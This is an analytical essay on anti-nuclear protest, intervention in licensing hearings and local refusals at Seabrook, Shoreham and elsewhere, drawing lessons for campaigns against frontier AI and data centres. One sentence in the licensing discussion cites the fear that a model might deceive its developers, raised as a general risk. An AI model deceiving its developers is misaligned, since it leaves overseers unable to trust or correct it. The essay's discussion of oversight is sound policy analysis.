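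An occupation can also be expensive and troublesome for the authorities. In 1977 New Hampshire had to guard and feed more than a thousand people, and those who refused bail added to the expense. But the state paid for this, not the company building the reactors. Thomson had also chosen to keep the protesters locked up, which another official might not do. When people tried to occupy the site again in October 1979, the police drove them off and made no arrests.

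The occupation was most successful at winning attention and recruits, and Thomson helped a lot with this. The Clamshell Alliance's *Clam Media* says the press would have lost interest within a couple of days if he had not held protesters for two weeks. Most of the national reporters went home, but one from the New York Times stayed until the last prisoners were released.

The occupation did not delay the reactor, but campaigners elsewhere copied the method. Downey counts three dozen similar groups in the next twelve months, including the Abalone Alliance in California and the SHAD Alliance in New York. Moyer (1987), an organiser who worked with the Clamshell, says in his guide for activists, *The Movement Action Plan*, that there were hundreds of new groups. He may have been counting every new local group, so Downey's figure is safer.

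### The offer of a lawful rally

The Alliance set its next occupation for 24 June 1978. To grow tenfold again, it needed 18,000 people, and by May more than 5,000 had finished training. But the company had put tall fences around the site, and members could not agree on whether to cut them. Some thought an occupation was pointless if they did not get inside. Others considered fence-cutting a form of violence, or worried it would scare off local supporters. The organising committee suggested letting each group decide for itself, but opponents did not want the two approaches mixed in one protest.

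The authorities knew about the argument. The state police had been watching the Alliance and photographing people at committee meetings, and the company had tapped some activists' phones. A few weeks before the occupation, Tom Rath, the state's attorney general, offered the Alliance a lawful rally on the site if everyone left afterwards, and he told the press about the offer before he told the Alliance.

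Moyer advises activists to stage "dilemma demonstrations", in which the authorities look bad if they arrest people and lose control if they don't. Rath had put the protesters in a similar dilemma. They would lose the momentum they had built since 1976 if they accepted his offer, but refusing it would make them look unreasonable to a public already hearing warnings about terrorists.

At first the Coordinating Committee followed its normal procedure. The spokes went home and found strong support for going ahead, especially among people who had spent months preparing. The committee replied that it would accept if the state met several conditions, including an immediate end to construction. The state and the press took that as a refusal.

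Then people living near the plant got nervous. Some received threats of retaliation if they let occupiers camp on their land. Alliance supporters on the coast called an emergency meeting and asked for a lawful rally, and all but one of the landowners withdrew their offers of camping space. At the next committee meeting, coastal members said they could not support an occupation that their neighbours did not want. After a very long discussion, the other spokes reluctantly agreed to accept Rath's offer.

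The committee reached a consensus but had little time to consult the thousands of people its members were speaking for. Many of those people felt betrayed. Some formed a group called Clams for Democracy, according to New Hampshire Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former Alliance staff member. The rally was peaceful and drew 18,000 to 20,000 people, including local residents who would never have gone to an illegal protest, but construction continued.

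In the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, Cindy Girvani Leerer, a coastal member of the committee, defends the decision. The Alliance had promised in its founding statement to stop the plant by occupying the site and to respect the right of communities to decide their own future. In June 1978 it could not do both. Leerer blames poor local organising and an obsession with ever larger occupations, which some members wanted partly for the experience. That seems fair, because the plan's next step after 18,000 people would have been 180,000.

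The quarrel went on after the rally. At a congress in January 1979, members considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March, more than 150 people spent a weekend in Worcester, Massachusetts, trying to fix how they made decisions. They agreed by consensus to let a 90 per cent vote decide when consensus was impossible. By June they were stuck again, over a plan to cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks. They endorsed the occupation on condition that a separate group ran it.

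That group, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, needed only a 75 per cent vote to make a decision, but its occupations still failed. In October 1979, 400 police officers used tear gas, water cannon and some clubs against two or three thousand protesters. Downey says the police kept them off the site, while the Alliance says some protesters pulled down fences and got in before the police drove them out. In May 1980, 900 officers easily turned back 1,800 protesters.

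These attempts also made the state look better than the protesters, according to New Hampshire Radical History. Thomson, who had locked up the occupiers in 1977, had lost the election in November 1978. Meetings shrank, and Downey says both groups had disbanded by the end of 1981. People protested under the Clamshell name again later in the decade, and police arrested 687 people at Seabrook in June 1989, the year before the reactor opened.

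### Were they winning without noticing?

Moyer met 45 Clamshell organisers at a conference in February 1978, before Rath made his offer. He expected them to be proud of what they had done, but they told him it had all been in vain because the company was still building the plant. Some wanted more militant action, and none thought they could gather enough people to stop nuclear power.

He stayed up most of the night preparing a talk to change their minds. He told them that successful movements go through stages, and that activists often despair just as the public is coming round to their side. He wrote in his later guide that opposition to nuclear power had risen from about 30 per cent to about 50 per cent by 1978.

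National polls do not support those figures. In 1976, 48 per cent of Americans wanted more nuclear plants and 31 per cent did not, according to a poll quoted in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. In a Harris poll in October 1978, supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts opposition at about 30 per cent just before the accident of March 1979. The pollsters did not all ask the same question, but 50 per cent looks much too high.

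Moyer has a better case on local plants. In the same October 1978 poll, 56 per cent opposed having a plant in their own community and 35 per cent supported it. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* describes this as a sharp reversal of Harris's earlier results. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) also found that most people opposed a local plant before the Three Mile Island accident. The previous survey in Rosa's series was in June 1976, so opinion changed during the two years when the Clamshell became famous.

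That timing fits Moyer's story, but it does not prove that the occupations changed anyone's mind. People may have been reacting to rising costs or to plans for reactors near their homes. Sympathy for the movement itself rose by only about four percentage points between 1978 and the summer of 1979, despite a serious accident in between. It is also unclear whether protest led to any reactor cancellations. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that the industry had begun to decline before the movement took off.

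The organisers were also right that they had failed in their goal of stopping Seabrook. Moyer was asking whether they had started a national movement, and they had. His stages are encouraging, but activists in failing campaigns lose heart too. A group that feels defeated would learn more by checking what has happened to opinion, funding and permits than by assuming that despair is a normal part of success.

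### Shoreham and Diablo Canyon

The protest at Shoreham on 3 June 1979 came about ten weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, when it was much easier to interest people in reactor safety. The SHAD Alliance brought about 18,000 people to the plant. Around 500 climbed the fence, and police made 571 arrests, but LILCO carried on building. The organisers combined a large rally with a smaller act of civil disobedience on the same day, whereas the Clamshell had felt a year earlier that it must choose between the two.

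In September 1981, the Abalone Alliance began blockading PG&E's nearly finished Diablo Canyon plant in California. Police arrested about 1,900 people over two weeks. The NRC issued a licence for low-power tests during the blockade, so the protesters had apparently failed to stop even the next step toward operation.

Then a young engineer at PG&E found that the company had mixed up the drawings of the plant's two mirror-image reactors when it worked out how to strengthen pipe supports against earthquakes. The NRC suspended the licence that November. Further checks turned up more problems, and the first reactor did not enter commercial service until 1985.

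An engineer with access to the drawings found the error in a few days, which the blockaders had not done despite nearly two thousand arrests. There is no good reason to think the blockade caused the engineer to look for it, though the publicity may have made the mistake harder for PG&E and the NRC to play down. Campaigners whose main complaint is safety may achieve more by helping people inside a company report problems than by organising a larger blockade.

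### What a site offers AI protesters

Frontier AI developers need very large data centres, and protesters can stand outside one or sit down in the entrance. Seabrook's owners could not move a half-built reactor, but an AI developer may be able to train its model in another building, perhaps in another country, and can run copies in many places once the model is trained. An occupation might still slow down a developer that is short of computing power, but it would have to last for weeks, and the police would probably end it much sooner.

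A site is more useful to opponents before anyone has built on it. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* (2026) cites the journalist Lila Shroff, who points out that people may not be able to stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model, but they can object to new construction at a city council meeting. Opponents have already got some projects cancelled that way. An occupation could draw attention to such a meeting, but the council would make the decision.

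Protesters who mainly want attention might do better outside a company's offices than on a construction site. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, after finding a one-day protest too easy to ignore, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. A longer protest does give reporters more time to notice, but a company can still ignore a hunger striker, whereas the governor kept the Clamshell protesters in the news by locking them up.

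### Nonviolence and threats

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes building superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development, condemned violence. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman, who found a note under his doormat reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

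PauseAI does not let its members do anything illegal, whereas Clamshell members trespassed on purpose and went to jail for it. PauseAI's rule is easy to explain to a worried neighbour, but it rules out the mass arrests that brought the Clamshell most of its publicity.

Besides declaring itself nonviolent, the Clamshell required its occupiers to complete nonviolence training and join a group whose members knew each other, so a stranger looking for a fight would have stood out. AI advocacy groups could do the same for their own protests, but it would not help much against someone acting alone who has never been to a meeting.

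Some campaigners think confrontational protesters can help moderate ones. Cathy Rogers, a consultant with the research group Social Change Lab, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but the group drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers also warns that violence can damage a whole movement.

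The Clamshell lost supporters before any violence occurred. Its occupations had been peaceful for two years when the landowners near Seabrook stopped letting it use their fields, because they feared what might happen next. An AI group that depends on people living near a data centre has the same weakness, and those people now have gunfire to worry about. The group should tell them how it trains and supervises its protesters before it asks for their help. If it waits until after a shooting to condemn violence, many of them may already have decided not to take part.

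## Intervening in licensing hearings

Two old conservation societies hired the lawyer Robert Backus in June 1972 to fight the Seabrook nuclear plant, four years before the first protesters walked onto the site. Most of New Hampshire's larger law firms had turned the case down because they did not want to oppose the utilities or had conflicts of interest, such as partners who were utility directors. Backus gives this account in the Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League*, named after the local group he later represented.

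Intervening in a licensing hearing took a lawyer, expert witnesses and years of patience, whereas occupying a site took a day's training and a tent. But intervenors could make the company hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

### From petition to appeal

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let people ask to join a case if the licence might affect their interests, and living near the plant was usually enough. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* covers 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases that ended before 1977, 18 per cent had no opponents and 33 per cent had a well-funded opponent. Many other intervenors were neighbours who did little more than watch.

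An intervenor then had to state its contentions, meaning the specific faults it hoped to prove. The licensing board rejected any that it could not settle in a case about one plant. For example, federal rules limited each member of the public's radiation exposure to 0.5 rem a year. An intervenor could not argue that this limit was too high, but it could argue that a plant was not keeping its releases as low as it reasonably could. The Carolina Environmental Study Group filed 223 contentions against Duke Power's McGuire plant, and the board accepted about a dozen.

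Each side could then demand the other's documents through discovery. At the hearing itself, the intervenor could cross-examine the company's experts and call its own. Amateurs often made mistakes at this stage. In a 1974 case over another Duke Power plant, the Carolina group agreed to a shortened hearing and asked the board to take notice of articles from technical journals. The rules allowed this only for generally accepted facts, so the board refused, and the group could not present any of its evidence on radiation. The board had already warned the group to get a lawyer. The group learned fast, and four years later it challenged the limit on accident liability before the Supreme Court.

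A losing party could appeal to an appeal board, then to the NRC's commissioners, and finally to a federal court. Judges rarely questioned an agency's technical opinions, so opponents did best in court when the agency had broken a rule of procedure.

Intervening was expensive. Cohen cites an estimate that fighting a construction permit properly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1974 the opponents of the Vermont Yankee reactor asked for $25,000 to take a minimal part in one side issue. Intervenors had to raise the money themselves. A 1978 bill would have paid some of them through a pilot scheme, but Congress did not pass it.

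Intervenors almost never got a licence refused. Backus says the NRC has never turned down a permit or licence for a nuclear plant. One of its licensing boards did refuse an operating licence, for the Byron plant in Illinois in January 1984, because it did not trust the company's checks on its contractors' work, though the company appealed and got the licence after more hearings. The Nixon administration was talking about a thousand reactors, and Backus's colleague Tony Roisman thought the NRC would have to reject at least one to keep any credibility. Seabrook seemed the obvious candidate because it was just behind a crowded beach.

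In Cohen's cases, the boards also ruled against intervenors on about three-quarters of the issues they raised, and only five issues ended in a major win for intervenors. Intervenors lost all 32 disputes about accidents, quality checks, evacuation and security, because the boards decided that these topics did not belong in a case about a single plant.

### Clams and cooling water at Seabrook

Backus came to think that opposing a reactor at the NRC was "akin to protesting gambling before the Las Vegas City Council". But the plant also needed a cooling-water permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and he guessed that an agency with "environmental" in its name might be more sympathetic.

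The company planned to draw in 824,000 gallons of seawater a minute and return it to the ocean 39°F warmer. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, wrote in *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979) that anything alive in that water would probably die. An expert for the League said the intake would destroy billions of clam larvae, which drift just offshore before they settle in the harbour. The company had to satisfy the EPA that the local fish and shellfish populations would survive.

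John McGlennon, who ran the EPA's regional office, approved the plan in June 1975. Lynch (1976) reported in the Wall Street Journal that his approval was only preliminary, but that the company took it as a "good faith" go-ahead. The company got its NRC permit in July 1976 and started work. That November, after hearing the League's evidence, McGlennon changed his mind and decided that the company could build the plant but could not run it with that cooling system.

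The NRC had relied on the EPA's approval, so it suspended the construction permit in January 1977. Four days later it put that order on hold, and after more hearings it suspended the permit again. Then a new president appointed Douglas Costle to head the EPA, and he overruled McGlennon in June. Work restarted on 1 August.

Costle had made the decision badly. Three outside experts consulted for an earlier EPA study had all agreed with McGlennon. Costle ignored the study and relied on a panel of EPA staff, according to Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga*. The League sued, and in February 1978 the Boston court sent the decision back because opponents never got a chance to question the panel. The court did not decide whether the tunnels would harm the clams.

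The company kept building in the meantime, although the NRC had warned that it might be wasting its money. The NRC's commissioners then voted 2 to 1 to halt construction from 21 July, and some 2,200 workers rushed to finish what they could first. A Clamshell spokesman called the order a "limited victory" in The Harvard Crimson's *Court Order Halts Seabrook Construction*. But Costle held a new hearing, let the League question his experts, and approved the tunnels again in early August, and work resumed on the 10th.

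The League went back to court and lost in May 1979. One of its arguments was that the intake would kill too many young flounder. The EPA had answered that a female winter flounder lays about 500,000 eggs a year, so the species could stand some extra losses.

The dispute therefore stopped construction for several months in 1977 and twenty days in 1978. Bupp (1985) says in *Seabrook: A Case Study in Mismanagement* that the dispute paralysed the project for three years, but that includes a year before the company had an NRC permit and long periods when the company was building. The League got some changes to the design. The EPA made the company lengthen the intake tunnel. The League also sought changes to protect the salt marshes, according to the University of New Hampshire Library, which keeps the League's papers.

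This was the opponents' best result in court, and it did not concern radiation. They got it by finding a second agency whose approval the company needed and bringing that agency a scientist with a specific complaint. NRC staff criticized the whole affair as "a system strangling itself in red tape".

### How Calvert Cliffs widened the hearings

The League was lucky that federal regulators had to consider heated water by then. In the 1960s New Hampshire complained that the Vermont Yankee reactor would heat the Connecticut River, and the Atomic Energy Commission replied that it was responsible only for radiation. The state sued and lost in the First Circuit's *State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969).

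In December 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Commission did as little as it could to comply. Its boards would ignore effects other than radiation unless somebody raised them, and it would not review plants that already had permits again until their owners applied for operating licences.

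Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged these rules, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in their favor. The Commission had to make its own assessment for every plant, whether or not anyone objected, and weigh the environmental costs against the benefits. After the ruling, it also had to compare each proposed reactor with other fuels and other sites.

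The Commission also had to review plants that were already running or half built. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for companies that applied in 1966 to almost 38 months for those that applied in 1970. Cohen thinks the new reviews and the backlog both contributed. In 1972 Congress became so worried about power shortages that for about a year it let the Commission issue temporary operating licences without the reviews.

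The decision did not stop Calvert Cliffs, which opened in 1975, but it gave later intervenors new issues to raise. At Nine Mile Point in New York, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the plant might not be needed if people used less electricity. The Commission at first refused to consider this, then gave in because it expected to lose in court. The board approved the plant anyway, reasoning that the company could use it to replace older ones. Shortly afterwards, the company put off construction for a year because demand had fallen.

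### Midland and the limits of the courts

In Midland, Michigan, Consumers Power planned two reactors that would sell electricity to the public and steam to Dow Chemical, the town's biggest employer. Mary Sinclair, a local science writer, and other residents intervened. Consumers had begun building in 1970 under a special exemption and got its construction permits in December 1972. An appeal board upheld the permits in 1973.

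The opponents persisted, and in July 1976 the appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the NRC. The court told the agency to consider energy conservation, among other things, and the NRC asked a licensing board whether to suspend the permits in the meantime, according to an NRC decision. The board left them in force.

On the same day, the court also ruled for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in a case about nuclear waste. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had adopted a rule that gave the environmental effects of waste a fixed, very small value in every licensing case. The commission had held a hearing on the rule without allowing cross-examination, and the court found this procedure inadequate.

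The NRC reacted by pausing new construction permits and full-power licences for about three months. It announced that two utilities, including the owner of Calvert Cliffs, could still load fuel and run tests at up to 1 per cent of full power.

The Supreme Court reversed both rulings without dissent in April 1978, in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC*. It held that Congress had set the minimum procedures agencies must follow, and that agencies could add more if they wished. Except in very unusual cases, judges could not order an agency to add procedures they thought were better. The Court also criticized the Midland intervenors for mentioning conservation without explaining it well enough to require the agency to look into it.

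Intervenors could still win when an agency broke existing rules, as Costle had. But the next year the Boston court cited *Vermont Yankee* against the League. The League had complained that the EPA's staff would not take a side in the second Seabrook hearing, but no law required them to.

Midland's worst problem appeared in 1978, when the building for the emergency generators began sinking because Consumers had not packed the soil beneath it firmly enough. Consumers itself reported the problem. Sinclair and another resident, Barbara Stamiris, then spent years questioning the company's repairs in NRC hearings. Consumers abandoned the plant in 1984. No board had ever revoked its permits, but the opponents had forced its engineers to defend their work in public.

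### Who caused the delays?

Utilities blamed their opponents for delays. Yankee Atomic, which ran a reactor in Massachusetts and did engineering work for Seabrook, told the NRC that the anti-nuclear movement regarded delay as its "best weapon".

*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a Congressional Budget Office study, first examined 24 projects that had recently received construction permits. The permits came an average of 10 months later than the NRC's 21-month target. The most common reason was an unresolved safety or environmental question, such as whether the emergency cooling would work or the ground was stable. Public participation delayed six of the projects.

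Ehrlich nevertheless attributes an average of about six months of delay to public participation, roughly the same as to the technical questions. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the six months apply only to projects that had such delays or include a lot of informal negotiation. He says that the causes overlapped and that he had to use judgement, so the six months are best treated as a rough guess.

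The evidence on construction is clearer. Ehrlich compared the planned fuel-loading dates for 84 reactors with their owners' latest estimates. The reactors were already running 26 months late on average, although the typical one was only about a quarter built.

| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of all delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
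| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Engineering and scheduling problems | 4.7 | 18% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |
| Strikes and low productivity | 1.0 | 4% |
| Late or faulty materials | 1.0 | 4% |

The NRC's actions caused no more than two of the 26 months of delay. Most of the other government-caused delay came from court decisions and referendums, including a Missouri vote that stopped a utility from charging customers for unfinished plants.

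So the utilities were wrong to put most of the blame on intervenors. But Ehrlich measured delay against the NRC's targets, which had grown longer. A company that applied in 1966 typically waited 13 months for a permit, so a review that met the later 21-month target took eight months longer. Some of that extra time came from the Calvert Cliffs decision, and the study does not count it as delay.

One group's lawsuit could also slow plants that nobody opposed. The Tennessee Valley Authority waited 32 months for its Hartsville permit, though no private party intervened. Congress's auditors found about seven months of unnecessary delay, including the pause that followed the 1976 court rulings. The NRC also caused delays of its own, taking 57 days to check that the application was complete, nearly double its limit, and 33 days to publish a short notice.

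In Cohen's statistical analysis, cases in which intervenors raised accident risks took about 11 months longer than others, after allowing for the year of application. Arguments over quality checks, evacuation or security were associated with about 7 extra months. Procedural objections, which utilities often called stalling, did not lengthen cases. Cohen concludes that the delays came mainly from the NRC staff's own uncertainty about safety. That is plausible, but her data were crude, and intervenors may have raised accident risks most often at plants that would have been slow to license anyway.

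### What the intervenors found

Ehrlich credits intervenors with first raising at least two problems that affected reactors in general: the emergency system that floods an overheating core might not work, and fuel could shrink inside its metal rods. After long hearings on the emergency systems, regulators set rules for every commercial reactor. Consolidated Edison shut its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than pay for a new system.

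In 1974, a utility argued before an Atomic Energy Commission appeal board that intervenors generally had "nothing to contribute". The board disagreed and said that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the important safety and environmental issues it dealt with. It added that not every intervenor was equipped to help.

These successes are consistent with Cohen's finding that intervenors almost always lost. Intervenors could lose an argument about one plant because it applied to every plant, and regulators could then act on it in a general rule. This did little for campaigners who wanted to block a particular reactor, but it probably made people living near other reactors safer.

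### Hearings open to AI's critics

As of the end of 2026, no government appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. China comes closest to licensing release, since a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers many generative AI services to the public, but citizens have no licensing hearing to join. In the European Union, the developer of a very powerful model must notify the European Commission but does not need permission. The United States requires no federal licence to train or release a model.

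Critics can still look for other proceedings, as Backus did.

| Proceeding | Does an outsider have a right to be heard? | Can the body halt anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit under Illinois law | No; an audit is not a public hearing | Not the auditor, who can only report |
| European Commission action on a general-purpose model | Only in part; businesses that build on the model can file a complaint | Yes; it can have the model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
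| Air permit for a data centre's generators | Usually; the public can comment and often appeal | Yes, but only the generators |

Illinois's audit law requires an outside auditor to check on the AI developer. Because the auditor works inside the company, the audit may turn up problems that an intervenor would never find. But in an audit, a worried resident cannot cross-examine the company's engineers or bring a rival expert.

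The European Commission has much more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The developer has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and an official panel of scientists can warn the Commission about a dangerous model. A campaign group can send in evidence, but it cannot insist on a hearing. It would do well to find a business customer with the same complaint, or to persuade the scientists to issue a warning.

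Air permits give ordinary people the best access. Some AI data centres burn gas to make their own electricity, and under the Clean Air Act large new sources of pollution need a permit before construction. The permitting agency has to publish a draft permit and take public comments. In most places, people can only make a statement at a hearing, much like a "limited appearance" at a reactor hearing. In Texas, people who would be affected by a plant can sometimes get a full hearing with witnesses.

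Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without an air permit at its data centre in Memphis, saying that temporary turbines did not need one. Residents packed a public hearing in April 2025 to complain about the pollution. In July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. If the department had refused, xAI could still have looked for more power from the grid. Nobody at the hearing could have made the company answer questions about whether its models were safe.

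Opponents who seek a wider environmental review, as at Calvert Cliffs, would need a federal decision to challenge. They would also face less sympathetic courts, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies wide discretion over how far such reviews go.

If AI advocates help to write a licensing law, they should pay attention to which objections it lets outsiders raise. Most fears about frontier AI, such as the fear that a model might deceive its developers, apply to many models. Under the old reactor rules, a licensing board could have refused to hear such objections for that reason. The law would need to let outsiders raise these dangers either in individual cases or in hearings on general rules, and give them access to documents and some money for experts.

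## Withholding state and local consent

Intervenors had to convince a licensing board that something was wrong with a reactor, but a county or state could also refuse to help the owner. Suffolk County, New York, refused to plan an evacuation around the Shoreham reactor in 1983, and Massachusetts later did the same at Seabrook. The NRC licensed both reactors anyway, but by then New York had negotiated a deal to close Shoreham.

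### Suffolk County changes its mind

For years the county and New York State both supported Shoreham and helped LILCO prepare for emergencies, according to *In the Matter of Long Island Lighting Company* (1985), a decision by a Nuclear Regulatory Commission appeal board. This did not commit them to much, because before the Three Mile Island accident a reactor's owner had to plan mainly for the area within a mile or two of the plant.

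After the accident, the NRC required far more. Rules it issued in August 1980 called for plans to protect people within about 10 miles of a reactor and to keep contaminated food and water from people within about 50 miles. The NRC could not license the reactor without "reasonable assurance" that this protection would be adequate.

The Senate and the House disagreed about what should happen if a state or local government refused to write an emergency plan. The Senate wanted to make an approved state or local plan a condition of the licence. The House wanted the NRC to list the states without good plans and ask for more powers if it needed them. They compromised in 1980 by letting the NRC accept a "State, local, or utility plan" that would keep the public safe. Nobody settled what would happen if state law prevented the utility from carrying out its own plan.

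Suffolk began to reconsider in early 1982, nearly three years after the big demonstration at Shoreham. Its consultants predicted that many people well outside the ten-mile zone would also leave by car. That had happened at Three Mile Island, where about 140,000 people left even though the governor had advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to go. Long Island also has few roads out, and people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive past the reactor to leave.

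In February 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents and that the county would not adopt one. Mario Cuomo, who had become governor the month before, supported the county.

### A private plan for public roads

The county asked the licensing board to end the case because there was no government plan to approve. The board refused, and in May 1983 LILCO submitted a plan that relied on its own employees, federal agencies and private contractors. They would direct traffic, close roads, tow away cars, set off the sirens, tell people when to leave, and hand out petrol from tank trucks at the roadside.

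Opponents filed almost 100 contentions against this plan. In the ten most important, they argued that a private company had no legal power to do these things. The board thought a state court should decide that question, so the county, the state and the town of Southampton took it to one. In February 1985 the court agreed that only a government could carry out some of the most important steps.

On 17 April 1985 the licensing board accepted many parts of LILCO's plan but ruled that the company had no legal authority to carry it out. A federal court later dated the refusal of the licence to 26 August 1985, but the appeal board says the licensing board's decision that day concerned a relocation centre for evacuees.

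### What the Supreme Court left to the states

LILCO appealed on the ground of pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter. It argued that Congress had made reactor safety a federal responsibility, and that New York was in effect claiming a veto over a federal licence.

The Supreme Court had considered a similar complaint in April 1983, in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. In 1976 California had barred new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. PG&E, the company that had given up Bodega Bay, argued the state was regulating nuclear safety. California answered that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, which would make it an expensive and unreliable source of electricity.

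The Court upheld the law. Under its decision, the federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more power stations, what kind to allow, how to use their land and what customers pay. A state can therefore refuse every new reactor for economic reasons, but not because it thinks they are unsafe. The justices accepted California's stated reason and did not investigate whether legislators were really worried about radiation.

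In October 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appeal board applied this reasoning to Shoreham. LILCO complained that New York's real motive was fear of radiation. But the company admitted that the state had passed the laws in question long before, for reasons unrelated to nuclear power. The board said that traffic and policing were ordinary state business and that it should not look for a hidden motive. It upheld the ruling against LILCO.

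This victory lasted nine months, until the NRC's commissioners overruled the licensing board in July 1986. They told it to assume that the county would respond in a real accident and would use LILCO's plan as its best guide. The assumption was hard to dispute, because few officials would leave people in danger to win a lawsuit. Suffolk's own county executive had come to share LILCO's view on this in 1985 and had dismissed the outside lawyers fighting the plant for the county, but the legislature's resolutions stayed in force.

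The county won its last big case in March 1987. A group that supported the plant had sued over the resolutions, joined by LILCO and the local school district. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against them in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987), printed in Environmental Law Reporter. The judges said that Suffolk had not prevented LILCO from seeking a licence and "simply has refused to cooperate". LILCO could sue if the county improperly obstructed its application, but it could not make the county help.

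So the county had a right to refuse, but the NRC could license the plant anyway. By the spring of 1987 the licensing board still had not made its final decision, and LILCO was earning nothing from its finished reactor.

### Why Shoreham closed and Seabrook opened

LILCO's May 1988 settlement with New York covered both the one-dollar handover of Shoreham and the company's future prices. The two sides revised it in February 1989, after the state legislature failed to approve the first version. When the NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence that April, LILCO had already agreed not to use it.

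In *Licensed to Kill?* (1998), a book-length study of the dispute, Joan Aron attributes the closure to a collapse of public trust in the NRC and the nuclear industry. She argues that LILCO's managers lost their customers' goodwill by refusing to take the public's concerns seriously. She also faults them for a basic failure of foresight, because they kept building after demand for electricity and the economics of nuclear power had changed.

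Aron's account explains well why a county that had once helped LILCO turned against it. It explains less well why the refusal worked, because many people near Seabrook also distrusted that plant's owners, and the plant still opened.

Massachusetts refused to plan for an emergency at the Seabrook reactor in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The NRC had just told its Shoreham board to assume that officials would help in an emergency, and in 1987 it made that a general rule. If a government refused to take part, the NRC would judge the utility's plan by assuming that officials would do their best and would probably follow the plan. Seabrook's owners wrote a plan for the six Massachusetts towns inside the emergency planning zone. The state challenged the new rule in court and lost, and the NRC licensed the reactor in March 1990.

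The NRC therefore treated the two refusals in much the same way. The two governments differed mainly in what else they could offer or threaten. New York regulated LILCO's prices and had set up a public authority that could buy the company out, so Cuomo had leverage. Massachusetts could do little to Seabrook's main owner except refuse to plan. New Hampshire's leaders wanted the plant to open, and that owner, which was bankrupt, needed something to sell.

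Both refusals delayed the companies. Seabrook's reactor was finished more than three years before it got permission to run at full power, although the owner's bankruptcy makes it hard to say how much of that delay Massachusetts caused.

### What a campaign has to prove

A campaign that wants officials to withhold consent should first check that they have authority over what they would withhold. In the reactor cases, state and local officials had authority over roads, policing, land and electricity prices. A county that declared a reactor's design unsafe and tried to ban it would almost certainly have lost in court.

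The officials also need a reason that falls within their authority, and evidence for it. California only had to show that its law had a plausible economic purpose. Suffolk's case was unusual because its resolutions were openly about health and safety. The licensing board suggested that federal law overrode them, but the courts let them stand. Other officials shouldn't rely on getting the same result, because Suffolk was declining to act, and a county that tried to regulate a reactor for the same reason would have been much easier to challenge.

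Even a lawful refusal may achieve little if the owner can get what it needs elsewhere. At Seabrook, the NRC accepted the utility's plan in place of the state's. Campaigners should find out who else could supply the land, permit or service, and whether the refusing government has anything to negotiate with once the owner starts looking for alternatives.

### Refusing data centres

AI companies do not need evacuation plans, but their data centres need land, water and electricity, and local officials often control at least one of these. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes what may be the closest match to Suffolk, in which a municipal utility authority suspended water and sewer service to various kinds of data centre at the unanimous request of the towns that run the authority.

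The number of active local groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). About 77 per cent of the votes went against data centres, and citizens had started more than half of the measures (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

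Many of the measures were milder than an outright ban. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and others are pauses of about 180 days. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that specifically voted to ban construction. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

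State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, so a vote may come too late to stop them. National Law Review adds that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents if new ones become harder to build. A campaign against construction could therefore make money for companies that built earlier.

Polls also show strong opposition to local construction. Gallup found in March 2026 that about seven in ten Americans were opposed, and The New Republic cites an August survey by Heatmap in which 75 per cent opposed data centres in their own community. People may be less sure about a wider pause. Straight Arrow's *New York becomes first state to hit pause* cites a Siena College poll in which 46 per cent of respondents supported a one-year moratorium in New York, 21 per cent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Americans were similarly split over reactors in 1978.

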